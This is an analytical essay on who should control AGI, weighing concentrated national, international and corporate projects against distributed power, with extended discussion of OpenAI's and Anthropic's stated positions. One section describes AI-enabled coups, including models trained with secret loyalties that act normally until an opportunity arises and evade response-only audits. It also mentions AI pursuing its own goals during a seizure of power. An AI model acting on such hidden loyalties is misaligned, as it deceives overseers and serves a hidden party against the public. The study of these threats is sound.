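Bostrom examined openness in AI research in 2017. He separated the control problem, how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get those who have it to use it for the common good. He expected openness to help in the near term, mainly because free software and published research spread economic gains. He thought openness would shrink the leading developer's advantage closer to superintelligence, because developers using the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data.

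A developer with a small lead can't pause for safety work without losing that lead. If a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is ready, a developer a year ahead can do the work and stay in front. A developer only a month ahead would lose its lead to any rival that skips the work, and a large enough field will probably contain one. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

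Agreement is also harder to reach among many developers, because each additional lab near the frontier is another party that can refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to agree.

On the political problem, Bostrom saw an advantage in openness because it would make a small group less likely to monopolise AI. The drawback was that it would also make a "singleton" less likely. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve global coordination problems. He did not equate a singleton with rule by a clique, because it could represent many people's wishes, and he thought that failing to form one might be catastrophic. He tentatively concluded that, for someone trying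 to minimise existential risk, the closer competition that openness brings looks harmful on both problems.

Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and governance, and that outside researchers might spot dangers that insiders had persuaded themselves to ignore. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. A project could publish its code and scientific results early and stop later, when the risks were greater. But he recognized that a developer that is free to stop publishing has not credibly promised to share advanced AI. OpenAI was in this position within weeks of its launch, when Sutskever and Musk agreed that it would become less open.

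### A national project

A few careful companies cannot stop others from catching up, so some supporters of concentrated control turn to governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, predicts and defends a single American project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the US government would be in charge. He argues that private companies cannot withstand the espionage they will face, so leaving superintelligence to them would amount to handing it to the Chinese Communist Party. He also thinks a technology this important needs a sane chain of command, which "random CEOs" cannot provide.

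The government may not need to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. A president might use it to claim the computing power needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban such training outside the centralized project. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

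The president would have the final say in most versions of this plan, acting through whichever department ran the project. Congress could cut off funds or change the law, and courts could rule on particular decisions, although secrecy would limit what either knew.

One objection to government control is that the government might be careless, or that whoever runs the project could use it to seize power. Aschenbrenner replies, as quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years", including through earlier technological revolutions. Others who favour a national project are less confident. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that traditional checks "weren't designed for this" and calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The analogy is awkward because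 an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers more specific safeguards, without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Development would stop at set checkpoints until the project had made a case that it was safe to continue. Either leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. An internal audit team would examine how the project handled risk, and another group, independent of the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

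She also wants bad news reported quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, she suggests a version of CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A researcher with safety concerns could have a surrogate argue the case anonymously, through a process that had to resolve the dispute, not just record it. The project would also prepare contingency plans for the theft of its weights and for an internal power grab.

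These measures would do much to prevent carelessness. They would be less effective against a president determined to misuse the project, because the board's authority would depend on the president obeying the law and on Congress and the courts enforcing it. They are also hard to reconcile with the argument for speed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to remain willing to abandon rapid development if they find that it cannot be safe, but that would be very hard for a government that created the project to beat China.

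A government could own more than one AGI developer. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes converting the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail financially, to keep their benefits in public hands. The government could still run the two labs separately.

### An international laboratory

A project run by many countries would answer foreigners' objection that an American president does not represent them. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

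In a project of this kind, the member states would decide together, and a majority could overrule any one of them. An outvoted government could still leave, and the country hosting the computers could seize them. If each country had one vote, the United States would have to give up most of its influence over a technology in which it leads. Votes weighted by contribution would be easier for the United States to accept, but would leave much of the control with the countries that already have it.

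CERN is in some ways a poor model for an AGI laboratory. It publishes its results and does no military work, but an AGI laboratory would have to guard its weights because they could be dangerous. CERN also has no power to shut down other physics laboratories. Nuclear weapons are a closer but discouraging precedent. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists favoured international control of atomic energy after the war, but governments paid them little attention, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. He adds that international agreements can take decades, and a new technology might leave much less time.

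### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require less of governments. Democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chip-making equipment freely within it, and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and defend one another. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that eventually the whole world would. Several companies could keep competing inside the coalition, so the proposal would concentrate control in a group of countries without creating a single developer.

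Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The other members could only exclude it, which would cut off its access to chips. Much of the real power would therefore lie with the few members that design advanced chips or make the equipment to produce them. Inside each country, regulators could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

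Amodei accepts that the wrong people could end up in control of AI even in a democracy, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely control it alone. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and might give judges or a legal review panel an off switch for those used abroad. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. Companies would need stronger internal separation of powers. Coalition members would have to adopt safeguards of this kind and reject AI-powered repression. Anthropic would gain commercially from a policy that kept chips from its Chinese competitors, though this doesn't make the security argument wrong.

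Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In terms of the race model, denying chips to a rival may reduce the number of serious competitors, but it could also increase enmity. Amodei's answer is to make membership attractive enough that outsiders prefer to join. The last step of his plan for slowing development is for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance.

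The United States has begun to build a coalition of its own. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals, which about two dozen countries have joined. Washington also wants the initiative to limit China's access to what China needs for advanced AI. Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) reports on a leaked State Department letter that warned 35 partner countries in August 2026 that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Pax Silica's members include Japan, Australia and South Korea, but also Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy. Washington appears to choose partners for their place in the supply chain and their willingness to side against China, and it sets the terms of membership itself.

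## The case for many centres of power

Every plan for concentrated control puts some person or group in charge, such as a company's board, a president or a council of governments. People who favour distributed control expect AGI to remove many of the obstacles that have kept such groups from seizing power and holding it indefinitely. Many of them agree that rival developers may cut corners and that terrorists would misuse AGI. But they think a small group that controlled AGI could do harm on a similar scale, and that nobody else might be able to stop it.

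### Why coups need people

A general who orders troops to seize the capital can't be sure that they will obey. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of coups as problems of coordination within armed forces. Units are more likely to comply if they see signs that the plotters are in control and expect others to support them. If enough officers doubt this, each has a reason to hold back. Their refusal doesn't always prevent a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest not to intervene.

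Hadshar gives two examples of other large undertakings that have needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon has needed 1.5 million.

AI could remove this constraint in stages. Armed forces might adopt AI because it is faster than soldiers and a rival already uses it. Government departments might use it to replace the officials who collect taxes and run the police. AI developers might use it to replace the engineers who would otherwise notice tampering with a model. At each stage, leaders would need fewer people to cooperate. Copies of one model would also tend to react alike to the same order, so plotters would have less reason to fear that half their forces would defect. Once the economy ran on AI, a general strike would hardly threaten the regime, which would also have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

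Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. But whoever controls the training decides which orders the AI will refuse. Thousands of soldiers and officials now make that decision separately, and a handful of people could end up making it in their place.

### Three routes to seizing power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could exploit this: AI loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

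A leader could openly insist on loyal AI. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours gives the example of military systems trained to obey a head of state or another official instead of the law. The official could then use them for a coup without hacking or deceiving anyone. Such training might sound ordinary, since soldiers are supposed to follow orders and a weapon that checks them first could lose a battle. But human officers also have to judge whether an order is lawful, and if the AI doesn't, the leader is the only one who decides.

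A hidden loyalty would not need anyone's approval. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The actor could be a company executive or a foreign government. The model would behave normally until it had a good opportunity to advance those interests. If it helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might buy one of those models years later.

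*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade audits that examine only a model's responses. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The developer may not have intended this, so it need not have been a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense, but a bias towards one person still reached a released product.

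Having several developers helps to detect secretly loyal AIs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) suggests giving the same problem to models from different companies and having them check one another's work. A plotter is unlikely to have compromised every company, so the other models should flag anything odd that a disloyal one does. A single project would have no independently trained model of similar ability for comparison. The check fails if one plotter compromises all the companies, or if one company's models become much more capable than the others', which the post considers more likely than not.

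Even without tampering, a few people with exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's could use it to plan a seizure of power, or to break into military systems and disable or commandeer them. Companies already use some models that they haven't released to the public. This route to power is the most awkward for supporters of concentrated control, because they want to restrict access to the strongest AI. A national project would be particularly vulnerable, because the same president would control both the armed forces and exclusive access to AGI.

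It is unclear how likely any of this is. Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. She hopes that armed forces will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but worries that conflict with another great power could make them rush.

A small group might also gain control without a coup. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute used for American AI, the council forecasts economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to, because their AI already steers every major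 decision. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version in which elections continue while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

The story shows how a company could gain control of a government through a council that the government created to win a race, with few steps that would look illegal from outside. It cannot show how probable this outcome is. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also treats gradual consolidation as probably more plausible than a coup.

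People who mainly fear losing control to AI itself have a further reason to worry about people plotting to seize power with it. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out, the plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check while it did so. If the AI had goals of its own, the plot would give it an unusually good chance to pursue them.

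### Corruption and fixed values

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) sees reasons for alarm about a single successful AGI project even if the people in charge have no wish to stage a coup. He compares such a project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers enormous power and corrupts those who use it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he accepts that a single project might be the best option available.

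One of Cotton-Barratt's objections applies even to a project that uses its power well. Everyone else would live at its mercy, which he thinks is bad in the way that slavery is bad even under a kind master. The comparison comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Cotton-Barratt would prefer an international coalition to a single company or country, but he doubts that it could win citizens' real consent early in a fast AI takeoff.

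Cotton-Barratt also explains how power might corrupt. Most people have both generous and selfish motives, and society rewards the generous ones. Generosity is hard to fake, so many people find it easier to become somewhat more generous. Someone with enough power no longer depends on other people's approval, and hears less criticism because others are afraid to offer it. People willing to act unethically may also be more likely to gain power, and may then persuade themselves that they were right. He expects organisations to change in similar ways, and to attract people who want to take them over.

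An AGI project without competitors could also ignore most people's preferences, whereas companies in a market have to offer something that customers will pay for. The project would have a lasting reason not to share power, because keeping it would leave more options open. The world might then commit itself to one group's idea of a good future before anyone else had time to consider it.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, calls this danger "value lock-in". It contrasts "unipolar" futures, in which one AI or organisation dominates, with "multipolar" futures, in which there are many. It also adds several risks to Cotton-Barratt's list: large institutions tend to stagnate, a single store of AI capability is a target for theft and extortion, an accident there could be catastrophic, and other nuclear powers might attack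 a project that seemed about to dominate them.

The post also links unipolar government to totalitarianism and genocide throughout history. This is weak evidence, since no government has ever ruled the world, and states with powerful rivals have committed many atrocities, often while at war with those rivals. The post's more cautious conclusion concedes that multipolar futures risk proliferation, continual takeover attempts and failures to cooperate, and asks mainly for more research into managing these risks.

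Cotton-Barratt thinks that even three projects would be noticeably safer than one. They would compete to sell AI to the rest of the world, which would make their customers harder to exploit, and could punish any project that behaved badly. However, they might collude. He also considers having one project train the strongest models and license many companies to adapt and sell them. This would spread the business more widely, but the project could still favour one licensee or cut off another.

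*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes the claim that power corrupts. It argues that past rulers did terrible things mostly because they were greedy, badly informed or afraid of losing power. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Soviet officials promised Khrushchev impossible increases in meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. The post argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, rich and well informed, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. The author expects most such rulers to become better people over decades or centuries of secure reflection, and puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90–99%.

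Cotton-Barratt thinks that pressure from other people makes the powerful behave better, while the post's author thinks that competition and fear make them behave worse. History cannot settle this, because no ruler has ever been completely secure, and the author admits that the post's estimates rest on little direct evidence. Even if the estimates are right, they are not very reassuring, because they put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%, and nobody could remove the ruler if it happened. The contest to become that ruler would also involve the competition and fear that the author blames for bad behaviour. The author says that a small group directed by a democratic system would be much better than one person.

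### Faults that insiders miss

Even honest and public-spirited developers make mistakes. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that safety depends on "error correction". Medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He thinks AI needs the same openness, and that this is becoming harder to achieve because researchers can work at the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

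The Foresight Institute's post offers some evidence from AI development. After companies release a model, the public often finds faults that extensive testing by the company and its contractors missed. A large number of users will try things that a small team wouldn't think of. Outsiders may also be more willing to report a fault that would delay a launch, because they have no stake in the launch date.

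Konwinski objects both to AI companies' secrecy and to the authority they gain by controlling the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that let the company silently degrade its AI's answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the deeper mistake was assuming that the decision was Anthropic's to make.

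He proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share computing power, state-of-the-art models and technical support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. Researchers could then work at the frontier without joining a private lab. His precedent is the early internet, which might have become a closed system run by telecommunications companies if people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee had not built open standards.

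The commons would let outsiders study how developers train models, question the finished product, and try methods that companies overlook. Konwinski admits that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will encourage new designs and safety techniques. Scarcity might also leave outsiders studying models weaker than the ones causing concern.

Konwinski's analogy with aviation also has a limit. Investigators learned a great deal from crashes, and airlines could ground a faulty aircraft. If an AGI's first serious failure were a catastrophe, people might not get to learn from it, and nobody can recall published weights after finding a fault. Public investigators also made flying safer without requiring aircraft makers to publish their designs. His argument therefore strongly supports independent access to the most capable AI, but it doesn't require developers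 to give that AI to everyone. He rejects "openness at all costs", but doesn't say when the commons should withhold a dangerous model or who would decide.

### Why the trend runs the other way

Building the commons would mean working against the economics of AI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, explains why in *All Watched Over* (July 2026). In the 1960s computers were huge and made by companies such as IBM, and many on the American left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists in California believed small, cheap computers could free people, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

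AI has so far developed in the opposite direction. According to scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into it, developers get more intelligence by using more compute, data and power, so the strongest systems need ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few organisations able to afford them could capture all the economic value they create. People might also hand more control to the AI itself to gain an economic or military advantage. Whoever has the newest AI keeps an advantage even though the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly.

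Barak denies that this trend settles how people will govern AI. He thinks no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a safety-conscious company or a benevolent AI. He writes that the United States had checks and balances, so it did not need its presidents to be saints. He wants people to build a similar distribution of power into AI from the start, since revolutions that concentrate power to achieve their aims often end in authoritarian rule.

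The essay is clearer about this goal than about how to reach it. Legislators could make the choices Barak wants, but they would have to impose them on companies and security agencies that benefit from concentration. Barak discloses that he wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, and says that it doesn't represent the views of Altman or of OpenAI, which is one of the few organisations that can afford the largest systems.

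Barak also warns against giving up freedom for perfect safety. The Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were real, as were the terrorists the National Security Agency was dealing with when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but he thinks Americans later saw that the loss of liberty had not been worth it. The comparison is a fair warning about how governments use threats, but it is less helpful for judging how much restriction AGI would justify, because neither the spies nor the terrorists could have killed most of humanity.

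### If malicious actors also get AGI

The main objection to distributed control is that, if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, spreading AGI could give a few malicious people the means to devastate civilisation. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. A gun gives each owner limited power, but AGI could improve itself and invent new weapons. The post argues that people could prevent such misuse only through pervasive surveillance, which would give ultimate power to whoever ran it.

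One reply is to improve defences, so that more people can safely have powerful AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Each part of a system built on seL4 can reach only the memory and functions it has permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't gain control of the rest. Its designers proved this isolation mathematically. Vehicles and other autonomous systems that used seL4 also withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The post also suggests paying people to use AI to find security flaws, and requiring the National Security Agency to disclose the flaws it knows about in American companies' products.

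These measures would help most with computer security, where a company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight. Protecting people from a new pathogen is much slower, because someone has to develop a vaccine or filter, manufacture it and get it to everyone. Defenders would also have to counter every kind of cheap weapon that AGI could design, because an attacker would need only one that worked. Good defences would still let society distribute more capable AI than it otherwise could. But someone would have to hold back the strongest models until the defences were in place, so this reply allows for at least a period of concentrated control.

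Staged access is a way to manage that period. A developer could give a new model first to people who defend networks and prepare for epidemics, then to vetted researchers, and finally to the public. Outsiders could look for faults at each stage, and the developer could stop the release if they found a serious one. This avoids making an irreversible decision all at once. But someone has to choose who belongs in each group and when to move to the next. If the developer chooses, Konwinski's complaint about needing permission still applies. By the time the public receives one model, the developer may have a much stronger one, so it could keep exclusive access to the strongest model indefinitely. Theft or a less scrupulous rival could also end the process early.

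A third reply is to limit the power of whoever holds the weights without publishing them, since publication would also let terrorists obtain the model. Legislators could require military AI to obey the law instead of an individual. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and better security inside companies could make it harder for executives to tamper with training. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more general design, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism. It treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses, and calls for institutions through which all four check one another.

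Such checks work only if people can enforce them. 80,000 Hours warns that those in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so their design offers little to people living under an authoritarian government with its own AGI.

Dividing power can also make abuses harder to see. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It found that fragmented systems, like centralised ones, can contribute to authoritarianism, and that they escape oversight because they are decentralised. The findings are incomplete because they rely on public information about systems that are often secret.

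Rulers who fear coups have long divided their forces into rival units so that no commander could take over alone. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, dividing control over computing would also help, but only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery. Twenty AGI developers that all rented chips from one company would fail this test, because the company could shut them all down. Three developers might pass it if they had separate chips and staff and answered to different authorities.

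## What AI companies say about who should control AGI

Companies trying to build AGI have argued for both concentrated and distributed control, and OpenAI has argued for each at different times. In 2018 it promised to help a careful rival build AGI first, and in 2026 it warned against letting a few companies control superintelligence. Anthropic argues that careful companies should develop the most advanced AI, while its chief executive warns that AI companies are a danger. These positions all suit the companies' businesses, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to compare them with what the companies do.

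### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, OpenAI pledged to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, because it worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

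The promise follows the logic of the race model, in which merging teams reduces the pressure to cut corners. OpenAI could make this promise because it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI. But it also insisted on staying at the cutting edge of AI, since it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. So it planned to compete until AGI was near and then stop, when its staff and investors would have the most to lose by stopping.

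The promise remained in place after OpenAI's first years as a commercial developer. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gave it the right incentives.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, does not include the OpenAI Charter's commitment to step aside for another AGI project. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That may be too strong, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But this is a much weaker commitment than giving up the race, and he doesn't specify when it would apply. Altman promises to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles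 change, yet he doesn't explain what happened to the Charter commitment.

The omission fits a change in OpenAI's stated concern about the period near AGI, which in 2018 was that there would be too many competitors and in 2026 was that there would be too few.

### Altman's "ring of power"

Earlier in April, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". According to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, the ring he meant was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'" rather than AGI itself. His solution, which Euronews quotes, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

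Musk had used the same image for DeepMind when he and Altman were founding OpenAI, and Cotton-Barratt used it for any single AGI project. Altman instead applies it to the ambition to be the one that controls AGI. This makes his solution less convincing, because a company can share its products with everyone and still have that ambition.

In the same post, Altman wrote that society would have to change its laws through the democratic process, even though this would be messy and slow. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* calls this a good instinct but objects that OpenAI has fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor vetoed. It also had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, the transparency law that California later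 passed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the time that the advocate's group had involved itself in Musk's lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group.

OpenAI's support for democratic control will be hard to believe until it accepts a law that goes against its interests, though a company can support democratic control and still oppose a bad bill.

### A personal AGI for everyone

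In *Our principles*, Altman writes that power in the future could belong either to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or to people "in a decentralized way". He thinks the second is much better, and wants to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He adds that access isn't enough, because AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone.

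OpenAI made the promise more specific on 8 June. *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), sets three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. It compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where the lasting benefit came from what people decided to do with it.

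Electricity is a good example of a technology that empowered people who didn't own power plants, but the benefits depended heavily on the supplier. Governments commonly regulated electricity prices and required companies to serve every household in their area. Most American farms got power only after 1935, when the federal government began lending money to customer-owned cooperatives. Altman and Pachocki mention public oversight, but they don't propose any similar measures for OpenAI.

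Altman also uses the promise of access to justify OpenAI's spending. He acknowledges that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". He argues that people will need a lot of compute to benefit fully from AI, so the world has to build far more of it and make it much cheaper. This is plausible, since a shortage would let the richest customers outbid everyone else. But the argument supports building more compute in general, and does little to justify OpenAI controlling so much of it. When chips are scarce, one company's advance purchases leave fewer for its competitors.

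Critics object that this approach distributes the use of AGI but leaves OpenAI in charge of providing it. OpenAI would train everyone's personal AGI, keep the weights and set the terms of service. The automated researcher strengthens the objection, because whoever directs such systems could gain far more power than someone who uses a finished product. Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and their internal estimate is that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

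OpenAI has partly answered the concern about concentrated control. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. OpenAI also published two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as noted in 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), a Chinese news report on Altman's views. But it has not published the weights of its frontier models. Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a few institutions control most of what AI can do. To meet that standard, OpenAI and its largest competitors would have to give up much of their present position, and Altman and Pachocki's plan doesn't explain how the companies would do so.

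OpenAI would benefit commercially from a personal AGI for everyone, which would give it the largest possible market and help pay for the compute it has bought. It could also use arguments against concentrated control to oppose rules that would delay its products.

### Altman's warning about fear

In August 2026 Altman suggested that fear of losing control of AI could lead to concentrated control. According to 凤凰网科技, he told the podcaster David Senra that some people were so worried about the risks that they felt a duty to protect the world, and would give up a great deal of freedom for safety. The outlet said he was probably referring to Amodei. Altman's alternative is the title of a TechRadar article, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

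In September, Altman named loss of control and concentrated power as the "two ways AI progress could go very badly", in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026). *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal framework for AI safety. The warning about fear is useful because people have often accepted emergency powers that outlasted the emergency. It doesn't show that any particular safety measure is excessive, and under OpenAI's own principles, the company will sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for resilience.

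Two days later, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reported Altman's view that a company's safety measures should not depend on what its rivals do. This is a sensible standard for precautions that a company can take alone. It is harder to apply to the pace of development. A company that slows down may lose its place to a less careful one, and Anthropic's argument for its own existence starts from that problem.

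### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Some dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers without such models could not study them. Some safety techniques work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow, and they may need a very capable model to prove to others that such models are dangerous.

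*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is the document Anthropic uses to shape the values of its AI model, Claude. The current version, published in January 2026, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Frontier models are expensive, so Anthropic has to earn money. The document describes commercial success as central to the company's mission because it pays for research and gives Anthropic influence over policy and the rest of the industry.

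In 2023 Anthropic recognised that this strategy could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Kaplan acknowledged that by 2026 some of Anthropic's releases were advancing the frontier. Anthropic could argue that these releases give it more influence, but they also raise the level its competitors have to match.

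### Amodei on companies and governments

In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks what would happen if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared. One of his fears is that someone would use it to seize power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about other autocracies with large data centres.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers AI companies themselves a risk, though he admits it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say so (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His reasons are that these companies control data centres, train the models and know best how to use them. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to "brainwash" through their products. A month later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported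 his unease at how suddenly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the industry.

The January essay also argues against relying on many AI systems to keep one another in check. Developers use similar training methods, and many systems might even derive from a few underlying models, so they might fail in similar ways at the same time. If attack is easier than defence, a small number of misaligned AIs could also do great damage even when most are well behaved. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the passage and adds that AIs differ more in power than people do, because one AI can have vastly more hardware and copies than another. These points weaken the case for distributed control as a protection against AI itself, but they do less to weaken the case for several independent developers as a protection against ambitious people.

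In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compares AI companies to the East India Company and the industrial giants of America's Gilded Age, which grew strong enough to capture governments or behave like them. For this reason he thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies, any more than to governments.

He wants AI companies to be checked in the way the Federal Aviation Administration checks aviation, where it can ground unsafe aircraft. A government agency or licensed private inspectors would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The government could block a model or withdraw one already released, and the law would have to prevent officials from favouring their political friends. He might want stricter rules if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent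 body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example of separated powers inside a company.

Altman and Amodei both want outside authority over companies like their own. Altman puts more weight on giving people powerful tools, and Amodei on institutions that can refuse permission. Both also want democracies to lead in AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Altman presents the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports.

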